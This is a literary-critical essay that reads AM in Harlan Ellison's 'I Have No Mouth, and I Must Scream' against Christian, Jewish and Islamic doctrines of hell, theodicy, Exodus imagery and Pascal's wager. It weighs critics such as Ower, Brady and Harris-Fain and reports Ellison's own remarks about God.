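# Hell, divine wrath and theodicy in fiction of tormenting machine gods

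## The religious ideas the readings rely on

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story by the American writer Harlan Ellison, is about AM, a self-aware war computer that has killed all of humanity except five people. AM keeps those five alive to torture them, and it controls their bodies and surroundings enough to make the torture last indefinitely. Readers looking for a word for this situation often take one from religion, because theologians had argued for centuries about an all-powerful being and people whose pain does not end.

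Calling AM wrathful, or its world a hell, means comparing them with particular religious doctrines, which differ on who suffers, for how long and why.

### Doctrines of hell

In Judaism, Christianity and Islam, hell is part of a last judgment at which God raises the dead and separates the righteous from the wicked. The philosopher C. P. Ragland, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell*, sorts accounts of hell by how long it lasts, what it feels like and what it is for. Scriptural images support more than one answer. In Isaiah, the faithful look out at the rebels' dead bodies, and the worm and the fire never end, which could mean that the rebels themselves feel nothing. In Revelation, the condemned are in torment "day and night forever and ever". In the Qur'an, when the fire has consumed the skins of the damned, God gives them new ones so that they go on feeling it.

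The dominant Christian view of hell is that it is a punishment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*. The traditional form of this view is the doctrine of eternal conscious torment, in which the damned remain conscious, suffer because they deserve to, and can never leave. Augustine, the North African bishop whose account shaped much of Western theology, took the lake of fire literally. He explained its endlessness by a miracle, through which the damned "can burn without being consumed, and suffer without dying" (quoted in *Heaven and Hell*). He justified the fire as retribution, the idea that punishment balances the scales of justice whether or not any good comes of it. He did not think it corrected or deterred anyone, or protected the innocent.

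Augustine's damned also suffer in their minds. They want above all to get out, know that they cannot, and regret what brought them there. Some later defenders of the doctrine kept the mental suffering but dropped the flames, because a God who burns people seemed sadistic to them. They hold that the pain of hell is separation from God, whom every human being ultimately desires.

On a rival view, the damned choose that separation, and God leaves them in hell to respect their choice, not to punish them. Ragland gives the reasoning in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. God wants loving relationships with people, and love requires freedom. People use their freedom to shape their own characters, and a vicious character is miserable to live with, in this life and afterwards. If God changed such a character by force, the resulting love would not be the person's own. So hell is, at the least,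 living for ever with the character one has made. On some versions, anyone in hell who truly repented could leave, and hell is permanent only because nobody repents.

Annihilationists hold that the damned eventually cease to exist. They may allow a period of suffering first, perhaps long enough to make up for the wrong, and they disagree over whether ceasing to exist is a penalty or a mercy. Ragland thinks their best argument starts from a traditional belief that God keeps everything in existence from moment to moment. If that is true, anything completely separated from God would cease to exist.

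Universalists hold that God will reconcile everyone in the end. Most still believe in a temporary hell, partly to make sense of the warnings in scripture. Talbott, in *The Doctrine of Everlasting Punishment*, argues that only universalism is consistent with the other essentials of Christian belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* distinguishes these camps by which of three incompatible claims they reject: God's redeeming love aims to win over every person equally; that love wins over everyone it aims at; and some people stay separated from God for ever. Augustinians reject the first and say that God chose to save only some. Arminians, named after the Dutch theologian Jacobus Arminius, reject the second because people can refuse God's love. Universalists reject the third and say that no one stays separated for ever. A church council condemned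 universalism in 553, but its decision required only a final division between saved and lost, which annihilation would satisfy as well as torment would.

Eternal conscious torment is therefore one position among several, although it is the one that most resembles the condition of AM's captives.

### Divine wrath and hatred

Divine wrath is God's anger at wrongdoing. Theologians usually treat it as part of justice, as a response to a wrong and in proportion to it. Hatred, in the sense they avoid attributing to God, is directed at a person and needs no offence. An angry judge who learns that the prisoner is innocent has a reason to relent, but someone who hates the prisoner does not.

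They need the distinction because they also say that God is perfectly good. A being who hurt people for satisfaction could still be immensely powerful, but nobody would have grounds to worship it as good. Ragland similarly suggests that punishment is a bad consequence that justice demands, whatever the recipient wants, and his definition does not refer to the punisher's pleasure.

The distinction between just wrath and hatred is less clear in practice than in definition. On the harsher psychological account of hell, the damned realize that they want God and sincerely repent, but too late. God's anger then outlasts the attitude that provoked it, which Ragland finds hard to reconcile with God's love for them. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Reformer, wrote of the biblical twins that Jacob "is taken into grace" without deserving it while Esau, "as yet undefiled by any crime, is hated". Calvin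 was writing about election, God's free choice of whom to save. Augustinians defend it by saying that God owes grace to nobody, while Arminians answer that it is plainly unfair. A critic who contrasts just biblical wrath with a machine's mere hatred is therefore using a distinction that most theologians want to keep, but that one major tradition does not always observe in its wording.

### Theodicy and the problem of evil

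A theodicy is an attempt to justify a good and all-powerful God in the face of evil and suffering. The difficulty it addresses is old, and its best-known modern statement is by the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. The trouble, according to Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, lies in three claims that most believers accept:

1. God is omnipotent.
2. God is wholly good.
3. Evil exists.

These three statements do not contradict one another on their own, so Mackie adds two principles: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. Together, the principles imply that a good omnipotent being would leave no evil at all. Anyone who rejects one of the five statements escapes the problem, and Mackie calls such solutions adequate, even if they raise other problems. He objects to thinkers who reject a statement to answer the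 objection and later assume it again without saying so.

One familiar reply is that some goods logically require some evils, as courage requires danger and sympathy requires pain. Mackie grants that this has some force, but points out that the world also contains cruelty and cowardice, which are opposed to sympathy and courage as misery is opposed to happiness. A God who cared most about the higher goods would want to eliminate these higher evils, yet they still exist. Believers usually attribute them to human freedom. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga built his free will defence on that idea, and Church Life Journal's *Hard Universalism, Grace, and Creaturely Freedom* says the defence targets the assumption that a good God must do everything possible to eliminate all evil. If God could have a reason to permit some evil, the contradiction disappears. Philosophers call this a defence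 because it claims only that such a reason is possible. A theodicy is harder to provide because it must state God's actual reason.

Endless punishment is the hardest case for either. With ordinary suffering, a believer can always appeal to what comes later, such as the character it builds or God's compensation after death. Nothing comes after hell, so Kvanvig, in *The Problem of Hell*, calls it the "most intractable version" of the problem of evil, one whose suffering "leads nowhere". Human freedom also explains hell less easily than it explains murder or war, because on the traditional account God imposes the suffering and keeps it going, by miracle if necessary.

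Ragland sets the argument out in two premises. A perfect God would not damn anyone without a morally sufficient reason, and there could be no such reason, so God damns no one. The first premise seems to follow from what "perfect" means, so the dispute is over the second. Harris (2025) notes in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism* that the most common replies name either God's justice or the freedom of creatures as the good that outweighs the suffering. Others say that human minds are too limited to rule out a reason. Leibniz proposed one possible reason in the 1670s, that the universe as a whole might have been less perfect without the damned. People with Kantian intuitions object that this uses the damned as a mere means.

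All of these arguments concern a God who is supposed to be good. A tormentor that nobody considers good raises no contradiction in Mackie's sense, and its victims' suffering needs no theodicy unless someone first claims that the tormentor is just.

### The demiurge and misotheism

Some religious thinkers answered the problem of evil by blaming a being other than the true God. "Demiurge" comes from the Greek word for a craftsman, and Plato used it in the *Timaeus* for a benevolent maker who gives order to the world. For Gnostic groups, which flourished from the second century, the demiurge is a lesser and flawed being who made the material world, rules it, and believes himself to be the only God. The true God is elsewhere and did not make this world. In Mackie's terms, the world's ruler is neither omnipotent nor wholly good, so the contradiction does not arise. Some Gnostic writers made the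 demiurge more ignorant than wicked, while others made him actively hostile. In all these accounts he has real power over his creatures and a false idea of his own rank, which explains why critics who write about tyrannical machines are drawn to the term.

Misotheism is hatred of a God whom the hater believes to exist. It differs from atheism, which denies that God exists, and from the complaint of a believer who still trusts God. The Book of Job shows the difference between complaint and hatred. Job refuses when his wife tells him to curse God and die, though he later accuses God of treating him unjustly. A misotheist can accept that God made the world and controls it, and deny only that God is good. In misotheism, a creature hates its maker. AM complicates this because human beings built it, so it hates its own makers while holding power over them that resembles a god's.

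### Pascal's wager

Hell also appears in the theory of rational choice. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in *Pensées* that a person who cannot tell whether God exists must still live one way or the other, and so should compare what each choice could win or lose. Someone who bets on God stakes a finite life for the chance of an infinitely happy one. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, put the argument in modern form, where *p* is the probability that God exists and each *f* is a finite value.

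| | God exists (probability *p*, above 0) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ | *f*₄ (finite) |

The last column gives the expected utility of each row, which is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the top row this is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁), which is infinite however small *p* is, while for the bottom row it is finite. A person who ought to maximise expected utility therefore ought to wager for God, even if God's existence seems very unlikely.

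The table treats damnation as a finite loss, *f*₂. Hájek and Jackson think this fits Pascal's text, since he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than mercy towards the elect. Many retellings instead make damnation an infinite loss. *Reversing Pascal* (Smilansky 2022), for example, summarises the wager with eternal torment as an infinite risk that only a fool would run. The advice is still to wager for God, but the reasons now include the threat of hell as well as the promise of heaven. Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future machine that punishes those who did not help to build it, resembles the version with eternal torment.

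Hájek concludes that the wager's infinite reward makes the argument invalid as it stands. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does a lottery with one chance in a million. The wager also leaves open which God to wager on. If a rival deity would inflict infinite punishment on those who backed Pascal's, the same choice carries both an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and subtracting one from the other gives no defined answer.

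The oddity remains when the rewards are finite. In "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2009, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average and the wallet only one, so he hands it over. Most people think something has gone wrong here, but philosophers have not agreed on what, because the obvious fix, treating very small probabilities as zero, leads to other paradoxes.

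### Likeness, descent and function

A secularized deity is a non-religious figure that keeps the attributes or the role of a god. The phrase can cover three claims, each needing a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the figure resembles a god in having features people ascribe to gods, such as vast knowledge or power over life and death. A careful comparison can establish this if it also counts the differences. Such a resemblance is easy to find, since any sufficiently powerful character will resemble a god in some respect.

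To claim descent is to make a historical claim that the figure, or the idea behind it, came from religious material, for example through an author's reading or a chain of borrowings between books. Evidence for this includes drafts, letters, interviews and datable sources. Resemblance may be a reason to look for such evidence but cannot replace it, because two writers who imagine absolute power can arrive at similar pictures independently.

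A claim about function is a claim that the figure does for people what a god does for believers, such as frightening them into good behaviour or giving a group its sense of mission. Because this concerns how people live with the idea, the evidence has to come from observing or asking them.

Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. Smilansky imagines a Perfect Surveillance State, whose police miss nothing and punish severely, and expects its citizens to obey it as believers ought to obey an all-knowing God. The state resembles such a God and serves the same function, but it has no religious ancestry. The word "goodbye", by contrast, descends from "God be with ye", though hardly anyone now means it as a prayer.

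The same three claims appear in arguments about forecasts as well as characters, especially forecasts of suffering risk. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of intense suffering in the far future on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. This definition concerns the amount of suffering and doesn't require a judge, a sin, or anyone who wants the victims to suffer.

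## What the text of Ellison's story supports

### The plot

Ted, one of the five captives, narrates the story. The first printing, in the science fiction magazine IF (1967), begins in what he calls their "one hundred and ninth year in the computer". China, Russia and the United States had each built an underground computer called AM to manage a third world war that had become too complex for people to run. One day AM "woke up and knew who he was", linked itself up, and killed everyone on Earth except these five. It brought them down into its caverns, where it stops them from ageing or dying. None of them knows why it chose them.

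The other four are Benny, a college professor AM has turned into something half ape; Gorrister, a peace campaigner it has made indifferent to everything; Ellen, the only woman; and Nimdok, whose name AM forced on him because strange sounds amuse it. Nimdok has a vision of canned food in ice caverns about a hundred miles away, and the group sets out hungry, half expecting a trick. On the way AM blinds Benny for trying to climb out, blows them off course with a hurricane, enters Ted's mind to tell him how much it hates him, and leaves them without food for months. The cans are real, but AM has provided nothing to open them with. Benny, mad with hunger and rage, begins to eat Gorrister's face.

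Ted then realises that AM, which has stopped them from committing suicide, may not be quick enough to stop a murder. He kills Benny and Gorrister with spears of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot revive any of them. It turns Ted into a "great soft jelly thing" with no mouth, fog where his eyes were and no means of harming himself. It also speeds up and slows down his sense of time. He thinks some hundreds of years have passed since.

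### AM's name and the Book of Exodus

Gorrister explains the computer's name at a campfire, as he has many times before, to keep Benny calm. It first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator. When the machine became conscious, people called it an Aggressive Menace, "but by then it was too late". Finally it called itself AM, meaning "I think, therefore I am", the sentence the philosopher René Descartes used to argue that he could not doubt his own existence. AM claims only that it exists with this name, whereas people had named it for what it did for them or to them.

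AM's name probably has a biblical source as well. In Exodus 3, God speaks to Moses from a burning bush, and when Moses asks his name he answers "I AM THAT I AM". Later in Ellison's story, AM appears to the captives as a burning bush. The name and the bush come from the same scene in Exodus, so Ellison is unlikely to have used both by accident, although he does not quote the verse and Descartes is enough to explain the acronym. Harris-Fain (1991), in *Created in the Image of God*, lists four earlier critics who noticed the story's debt to Exodus.

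Several smaller details support the same reading. In Exodus, God feeds the Israelites manna, a food that falls from heaven. On the second day of the captives' march, AM sends down "manna" that tastes like "boiled boar urine", and they eat it. When an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, archangels bring back their mangled bodies while a heavenly choir sings "Go Down Moses", a spiritual about God's command that Pharaoh let his people go. Ted mentions boils and locusts among the things the captives endure, and after the killings AM brings night and sends locusts. Boils, locusts and darkness are among the plagues God uses to force Pharaoh to free the Israelites.

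Ellison turns each of these details from Exodus against the captives. In Exodus, God speaks from the burning bush to announce a rescue, keeps the freed people alive with manna, and sends plagues on their oppressor. AM uses the bush to tell its starving prisoners that they may eat the giant bird that caused the hurricane if they can kill it, then leaves them two crude bows with arrows and a water pistol. Its manna prolongs their captivity, and its plagues fall on them.

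The text gives less certain support for reading the hanging body as a Crucifixion. The story opens with Gorrister's corpse hanging upside down by the sole of one foot, its throat cut from ear to ear and its blood gone. The living Gorrister then walks up to look at it, and the others realise that AM has tricked them. Ower (1974), in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, reads the scene as a travesty of the Crucifixion. This reading has some support, since the dead man turns out to be alive, but there is no cross, and Ted compares Gorrister's reaction to that of someone who has seen "a voodoo icon". A slaughtered animal would fit the cut throat and drained blood at least as well. The nails come later, when AM fixes the captives to the floor through the soles of their shoes before the earthquake.

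Near the end, Ted lists the places the group passed through on the way to the ice: a cavern of rats, a path of boiling steam, the country of the blind, the slough of despond and the vale of tears. Harris-Fain traces the slough to John Bunyan's *Pilgrim's Progress*, a seventeenth-century allegory of a Christian's journey to heaven. Unlike Bunyan's pilgrim, who reaches the Celestial City, Ted's group arrives at a heap of cans. The country of the blind comes from a story by H. G. Wells, and "vale of tears" is a traditional Christian phrase for the world as a place of suffering.

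*Cogito Ergo Sum*, Craver's online essay comparing AM with Milton's Satan, also draws a parallel with Dante's *Inferno*, where Satan is stuck in ice at the bottom of hell. Craver likens the ice caverns to that place because the captives go deeper into AM until they see it face to face. In the caverns, however, the captives find tinned fruit and do not see AM. The story repeats Bunyan's phrase word for word, so close reading can trace it to an earlier religious book, though Ellison need not have taken it directly from there because it had long been a common expression. Close reading can show only a likeness to Dante, because a writer can put ice at the end of a terrible journey without having read the *Inferno*.

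### AM's hatred and the reason for it

AM addresses Ted at length only once. It enters his mind as a steel pillar with neon lettering, which may be another allusion to Exodus, where God leads the Israelites at night as a pillar of fire. AM tells him that its circuits run for 387.44 million miles. It says that if the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of them, that would not equal a billionth of the hatred it feels for humans at that instant.

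AM gives no reason in this speech. Ted supplies one afterwards, and says that AM had done all this to make him understand. Human beings had made AM conscious by accident. "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it," Ted explains. AM was a machine and could not stop being one:

> He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong.

AM could only exist, which is all it claims in its name. In its rage it killed almost everyone, but it was still trapped. So it spared five people for what Ted calls "a personal, everlasting punishment". Ted thinks this will never reduce AM's hatred and only keeps AM amused and in practice at hating.

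Ted calls the same treatment both "revenge" and "punishment". The difference affects whether AM's anger resembles divine wrath, which must respond to a wrong and be in proportion to it. AM does have a complaint, since people carelessly made a mind and gave it nothing to do with its thoughts. But killing billions of people is out of proportion to that complaint, and Harris-Fain notes that there is no certain sign that any of the five helped build AM. He compares their punishment to Exodus 20:5, in which God speaks of "visiting the iniquity of the fathers upon the children". AM's choice of victims therefore has a biblical precedent, whether or not such a punishment could ever be just.

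Ted also gives a second motive, "the innate loathing that all machines had always held" for the soft creatures who built them. If machines loathe people by nature, AM's loneliness and frustration are not needed to explain its hatred. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, describes AM's wrath as god-like in scope but finds its motive the most problematic point in the story, because a conscious machine without built-in emotions might not feel like doing anything. Harris-Fain suspects that Ted, who has plenty of hatred himself, is attributing it to machines. He writes that it is difficult to imagine a toaster bearing malice against its makers.

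### Ower's argument that AM is God inverted

Ower tries to combine these allusions into a single account of AM. He starts from the corpse that hangs upside down and takes inversion to be the principle of the whole story, in which AM is the reverse of the Christian God of love.

Ower then compares the captives with the Israelites. God chooses the Israelites and leads them out of Egypt towards a promised land. AM has also chosen a people, but in order to hate them, and it keeps them in what Ower calls a "perpetual Egyptian bondage". Ower knows that the God of Exodus can be terrifying too, but he sees that God's wrath and judgment as expressions of "righteousness, justice and love". Ower brings this premise to the story, since nobody in it defends the God of Exodus. A reader who thinks that the plagues were unjust will find AM more like that God than Ower does.

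Most of the argument depends on AM's name, because Ower contrasts its two sources. "I am that I am" implies a God who depends on nothing, whom nobody made or designed, and who is perfectly happy alone. "I think, therefore I am" implies a mind that knows itself as separate from everything else. It can perceive, understand and manipulate the physical world but can never be part of it. Ower compares it to Tantalus, whom the Greek gods condemned to stand for ever within sight of food and water he could not reach. This mind also understands its own limits, and so comes into conflict with itself and with whoever made it.

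Like God, AM is alone for ever, but God lacks nothing, whereas AM, as Ted says, cannot wander, wonder or belong. Ower concludes that AM's isolation is a parody of God's self-sufficiency, and that its real condition is Satan's. He finds support in AM's cruelty and in the story's infernal imagery, which reminds him of Dante and of the painter Hieronymus Bosch.

This argument is strong mainly because it does not depend on the doubtful Crucifixion reading. It rests on AM's name and grievance, both of which Ellison states openly. Calling AM "Satan" is harder to justify. A conscious being that knows it is permanently cut off from what would satisfy it could be the devil, but many Christians also describe an ordinary damned soul that way.

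Ower also contrasts AM's creation with humanity's. God made human beings in his own likeness, and they complete the relationship by loving him in return, but human beings made AM during a world war, in the likeness of what they had become, and AM responds with hatred. Ower calls AM "half the tragic victim and half the demonic expression" of human creativity. In his view, AM's contempt for its captives hides envy of their bodies, their capacity for love and, most of all, their ability to die.

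The story offers more support for the claim that AM envies human life than for the claim that it envies death. Ted's list of what AM cannot do suggests that it wants what people have. Ower also sees AM's own condition in Ted's punishment, and the text supports this. Ted ends up conscious but nearly helpless, unable to speak or die. Like AM, he can think but do almost nothing with his thoughts, and the story's title describes them both. The evidence that AM envies death is weaker. AM is furious when four of its captives die, but Ted's simpler explanation is that someone has taken its toys away. Ower treats AM's removal of its own circuitry as a frustrated wish to destroy itself, while Ted attributes it to perfectionism.

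### Brady, Harris-Fain and the revised text

Charles J. Brady subtitled his 1976 essay on the story "Ellison's Macabre Exodus". According to Harris-Fain, Brady thinks Ellison is attacking "God-the-puppet-master", a god who controls everything from behind the scenes. Brady regards this god as an idol, a false picture of God, and so concludes that the story is ultimately not blasphemous.

The story supports the image of AM as a puppet-master, since AM jerks Benny to his feet "like a puppet" before blinding him. But Brady's reading also requires a real God whom the idol misrepresents, and the story gives much less evidence for that. The best evidence is Ted's remark, after the killings, that AM has strength and talent "but he was not God". Ted has an idea of what God could do, and AM falls short of it, but Ted does not claim that such a God exists. When he begs Jesus to free the captives or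 kill them, he adds "if there ever was a Jesus", and nobody answers. Harris-Fain disagrees with Brady and thinks that Ellison meant to blaspheme, though he bases this partly on Ellison's own remarks about God.

Harris-Fain discusses the idea in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. People made AM, so AM reflects them, and Harris-Fain thinks that AM and Ted also reflect each other. Both are immortal and full of hatred. AM's builders sank shafts into the earth, and when AM looks into Ted's brain it finds a pit with things murmuring at the bottom. Ted uses the unusual word "chittering" for both minds. Unlike AM, Ted overcomes his hatred long enough to free the others, although this leaves him alone with AM for ever.

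Harris-Fain thinks the killings fulfil, in reverse, Christ's saying that the greatest love is to lay down one's life for one's friends, since the friends die and Ted lives on. Ower had called the killing of Ellen an act of "Christ-like self-sacrifice", but Harris-Fain prefers to see Ted as a human hero whom others could imitate. He concludes that Ted, not AM, is both human and godlike.

Harris-Fain also compared the magazine text with four of Ellison's later books. Frederik Pohl, who edited *If*, had removed or softened some of the sexual material, and the books restored it. More important for the religious readings, the 1979 and 1987 collections contain lines about God that the earlier versions lack.

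| Passage | IF, March 1967 | Collections of 1979 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who cares what day it is | It matters "to it" | It matters "to him ... it... AM" |
| AM's laughter when the captives have sex | "The machine giggled" | Ted adds that he sometimes thinks of AM as "God as Daddy the Deranged" |
| AM's grievance | "He was a machine." | "AM wasn't God, he was a machine." |

Readers who know only the revised text may assume that these lines were always there. The study guide LitCharts quotes both of the additions about God in its discussion of AM's divinity. Ower and Brady published before 1979, so neither could have drawn on them. The magazine version gave them enough evidence, since it already has the name, the bush and the manna. It also has Ted's two contradictory verdicts. In the middle of the story he decides that "if there was a God, the God was AM", and near the end he decides that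 AM was not God.

An interpretation of the story can depend on a single word in the edition a critic uses, as Harris-Fain reports from his own experience. In the magazine and in two of Ellison's books, Ted says that Ellen had "five men all to herself", although there are only four men in the caverns. Harris-Fain was prepared to argue that AM was the fifth, but he dropped the idea after seeing the later collections and asking Ellison about it.

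### God, Satan, demiurge or hell

In his 1977 book on Ellison, George Edgar Slusser made the best-known objection to treating AM as a god. According to *Short Stories for Students* (2002), he argued that AM is not a god because, although it can keep its captives from dying, it cannot create life. LitCharts makes the same objection and adds that people created AM, whereas a god is supposed to have created people.

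The passage behind this objection says only that AM "could not bring them back" from the dead, which doesn't mean that AM cannot create life. AM also appears to have made the hurricane bird, which breathes, moves and sleeps, and which Ted sees as a great deal of meat. Ted uses the word "create" for what AM did. But the bird may be an illusion, and Ted expects it to vanish when AM tires of it, so Ellison leaves the matter open. Harris-Fain sides with Slusser, noting that Ellen has had no children in 109 years although AM would presumably like more people to torture, but her childlessness could equally be AM's choice.

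AM is much more clearly limited in another way, because it did not see the murders coming, or did not see them in time. An all-knowing and all-powerful being would not have lost four prisoners to attacks with icicles. AM therefore lacks the omnipotence of the God in Mackie's argument, and nobody in the story thinks it is good.

AM deliberately imitates God. The critic Willis McNelly, whom Harris-Fain quotes, wrote that AM knows the ancient myths and "uses its knowledge to pervert and negate them". Reading AM as a parody of God explains nearly all the allusions to Exodus, including those that would be absurd if AM were simply God, such as the water pistol.

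The comparison with Satan explains AM's motive better. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan is among the highest angels. He rebels when God sets the Son above him, loses, and takes revenge on humankind. Craver finds the same pattern in AM, which can see a good that it will never have and so makes others as miserable as it is. But two pieces of Craver's evidence are not in the story. AM's line about being "in hell, looking at heaven" comes from a 2002 BBC radio play. Craver also says Ted created AM, but in the magazine version AM's inventors have "long-since gone to dust".

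AM resembles Milton's Satan only as a resentful creature that takes revenge on its makers. AM never had a heaven to lose and has nobody above it, whereas Satan acts under a God who has already beaten him. If AM is Satan, then God is the human race, which is dead except for the five people in AM's caverns.

Neither Ower nor Harris-Fain calls AM a demiurge, and the label fits only in part. AM is a flawed power that rules a closed world, much of which it made itself, including the artificial sun. But the demiurge does not know his own rank, whereas AM knows who made it and what it cannot do, and this knowledge enrages it. The story also gives no sign of a true God elsewhere, since only the burnt surface of the Earth lies outside AM. Joseph Francavilla comes nearest to this kind of reading. According to *Short Stories for Students*, he sees the ending as an "eternal struggle" of irreconcilable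 forces, in the manner of Manichaeism, an ancient religion in which good and evil are opposed powers. Ted and AM do face each other for ever, but by then Ted is a lump of jelly and hardly counts as an opposing power.

The text most directly supports reading AM as a place. The captives live in its "belly", and Ted calls it a "soulless world". As AM leaves Ted's mind, it murmurs "to hell with you", then adds brightly, "but then you're there, aren't you". The captives' bodies recover so that the pain can go on. Ellen and Nimdok come back from the earthquake mangled and are soon walking again, which recalls the new skins God gives the damned in the Qur'an.

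For most of the story, the characters' suffering differs from eternal conscious torment in one large respect, because death would end it. Ted thinks of the four dead as "safe at last", so he sides with those annihilationists who regard ceasing to exist as a mercy. His own situation closely fits the traditional doctrine only after the killings, when AM has made certain that he will "suffer eternally" and cannot kill himself. Even then, nobody judges his life as a whole. AM punishes Ted in particular for only one deed, the killing of his companions, which he believes was a kindness.

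A reader can combine this with Ower's account. AM would then be both a hell and its own prisoner, and would sometimes pose as God.

### Ted as a witness

All of this evidence comes from Ted, and AM may have damaged his mind. In the middle of the story he says that he is the only one still sane, that AM has not tampered with his mind, and that the other four are in league against him. Then the mood passes and he begins to cry. The text that Henningfeld (2002) quotes makes his protest more emphatic by adding "Really!" and "Not at all", and she compares him with Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators. Poe's readers can usually work out what really happened, but Henningfeld argues that nobody can do so here because there is no other source to check Ted against. She asks whether there were ever five survivors, since everything might be taking place in Ted's head.

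Ted's reliability matters most for the killings, because anyone who admires them as a sacrifice has to trust his account of his reasons. If he was still paranoid in the ice cavern, he may have murdered people he thought were his enemies. Slusser could not tell whether Ted acted from "misguided love or disguised hate". Ted is also unsure whether Ellen wanted to die. He could not read her face, and says only that "it might have been thank you", followed by "Please".

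Some evidence favours Ted. At the start of the story, Gorrister asks why AM does not "just do us in and get it over with", and Ted remarks that he was speaking for all of them. So Ted did not invent the wish to die. Ellen also kills Nimdok without instruction from Ted, which suggests she had reached the same conclusion. These details come from Ted as well, but a narrator trying to excuse himself would probably have made Ellen's last expression easier to read.

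The religious evidence also depends on Ted's narration, some of it more than the rest. "Manna" is Ted's word for what AM sent down, and he may have given the slough of despond its name, but he reports the burning bush and the choir singing "Go Down Moses" as AM's doing. If those reports are accurate, AM knows Exodus and is using it to mock its prisoners. If they are not, Ted is using the religious language he grew up around to describe a torturer he does not understand. Slusser leans towards the second possibility, calling Ted "the true creator of this hate machine". Harris-Fain accepts that Ted projects his hatred on to AM, but thinks AM cannot be only a delusion unless the entire story is one.

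Ted narrates the story, so close reading cannot establish whether he or AM thought of the burning bush and the choir. Claims about the story's imagery don't depend on the answer, because Ellison put both images there in either case. Claims about AM's inner life, such as Ower's that it hates itself, are less secure because they rely on a frightened man's account of his captor. The text offers even less support for claims about what Ellison himself believed about God.

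Later printings include some material that Ted does not narrate. Between some of the scenes Ellison placed "talk-fields", strips of computer code that stand for AM's own voice, which *If* had left out. The strips can be decoded, although the critic Joann P. Cobb argued that readers cannot decipher them and so have to rely on Ted to interpret AM. Harris-Fain reports that Ellison designed them to read "I think, therefore I AM" and "Cogito ergo sum", the Latin for the same sentence. They support Gorrister's explanation of the name, but the link with Exodus 3:14 still depends on the burning bush, which Ted narrates.

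## What Ellison said about AM and gods

Ellison, who died in 2018, talked readily about God for most of his life, but little of what he said about AM can be dated to the 1960s. He gave his fullest account of the machine in an interview at 79, forty-six years after the story appeared.

### A Jewish atheist from Ohio

Ellison grew up in the 1930s and 1940s in Painesville, a small town in Ohio. His was the only Jewish family there, according to Critics at Large (2012), and people regularly beat him up and preached at him for being Jewish. In a 2005 interview quoted in The Forward's *Sci-Fi Visionary Harlan Ellison Reveled In His Jewishness*, he remembered a girl following him home from school. He ran home crying after she told him that he would go to hell for not believing in Jesus, and that she would not give him any water when he wanted it there.

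Ellison gave up religion early, though accounts differ on when. In 2013 he said he had recognised it as mythology in kindergarten. Chrononauts' *Episode 46.5 transcription* (2025), a podcast that relies on Nat Segaloff's biography *A Lit Fuse*, places the decisive moment at his father's funeral in 1949, when he saw a list in the synagogue that ranked the dead by how much money they had given. Both accounts could be true, since the funeral may have confirmed doubts he already had.

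In 2013 and again in 2017, Ellison called himself a "stiff-necked Jewish atheist", a phrase he credited to the jazz critic Nat Hentoff. In Exodus, God calls the Israelites "stiff-necked" after they worship the golden calf.

Ellison's usual argument against God was about fairness. In a 2008 documentary quoted in the Freedom From Religion Foundation's *Harlan Ellison*, he ridiculed football players who thank God for a touchdown, because God would then have to be against the other team. He said he did not believe that such a God ran the universe and added, "I go with Mark Twain," but did not explain which of Twain's opinions he meant. Harris-Fain attributes to Twain the remark that anyone who believes in an all-powerful deity and looks at the state of the universe must conclude that God is "a malign thug". An atheist can accept that argument, because it describes only what God would be like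 if God existed. In Mackie's terms, it keeps God's omnipotence and gives up God's goodness.

This background makes it likely that Ellison knew Exodus well, and it shows that his neighbours had told him about the Christian hell, but it does not show that he based AM on either. The girl who would withhold water in hell is rather like AM, which gives starving people cans they cannot open, but this resemblance is the only evidence of a connection. Ellison also despised biographical criticism. In The A.V. Club's *Harlan Ellison, Part Two*, an interview from May 2008, he mocked critics who explain a story by the boils its author had on his neck as a child, and he said that an artist's life should have no influence on how people judge the work.

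### What Ellison said AM was

In a 1991 essay, Harris-Fain quotes Ellison, without giving a date, as saying that AM represents "the dichotomous nature of the human race, created in the image of God", which includes "the demon in us". Other remarks that Harris-Fain collected help explain why an atheist would mention God's image. Ellison wrote in a 1979 collection that he had faith in people and not in gods, and he told two interviewers, "There is no God.... We are God." On this account, both the divine and the demonic in AM are human. *The Essential Ellison* (1987) similarly says that AM is a god only in having godlike powers.

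Ellison put it differently in 2013, when Toperzer (2013), in *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, asked him about the computer game based on the story and he remarked that "AM is God". Asked to explain, he said he had given God the characteristics of the universe, which he saw as random and without mercy, giving a person a lottery win one day and colon cancer another. He also said that AM had people's flaws because people had built it. He compared it to a knife, which can whittle a flute for a child or kill someone for their food stamps, and described AM as frustrated and trapped, like an unloved child.

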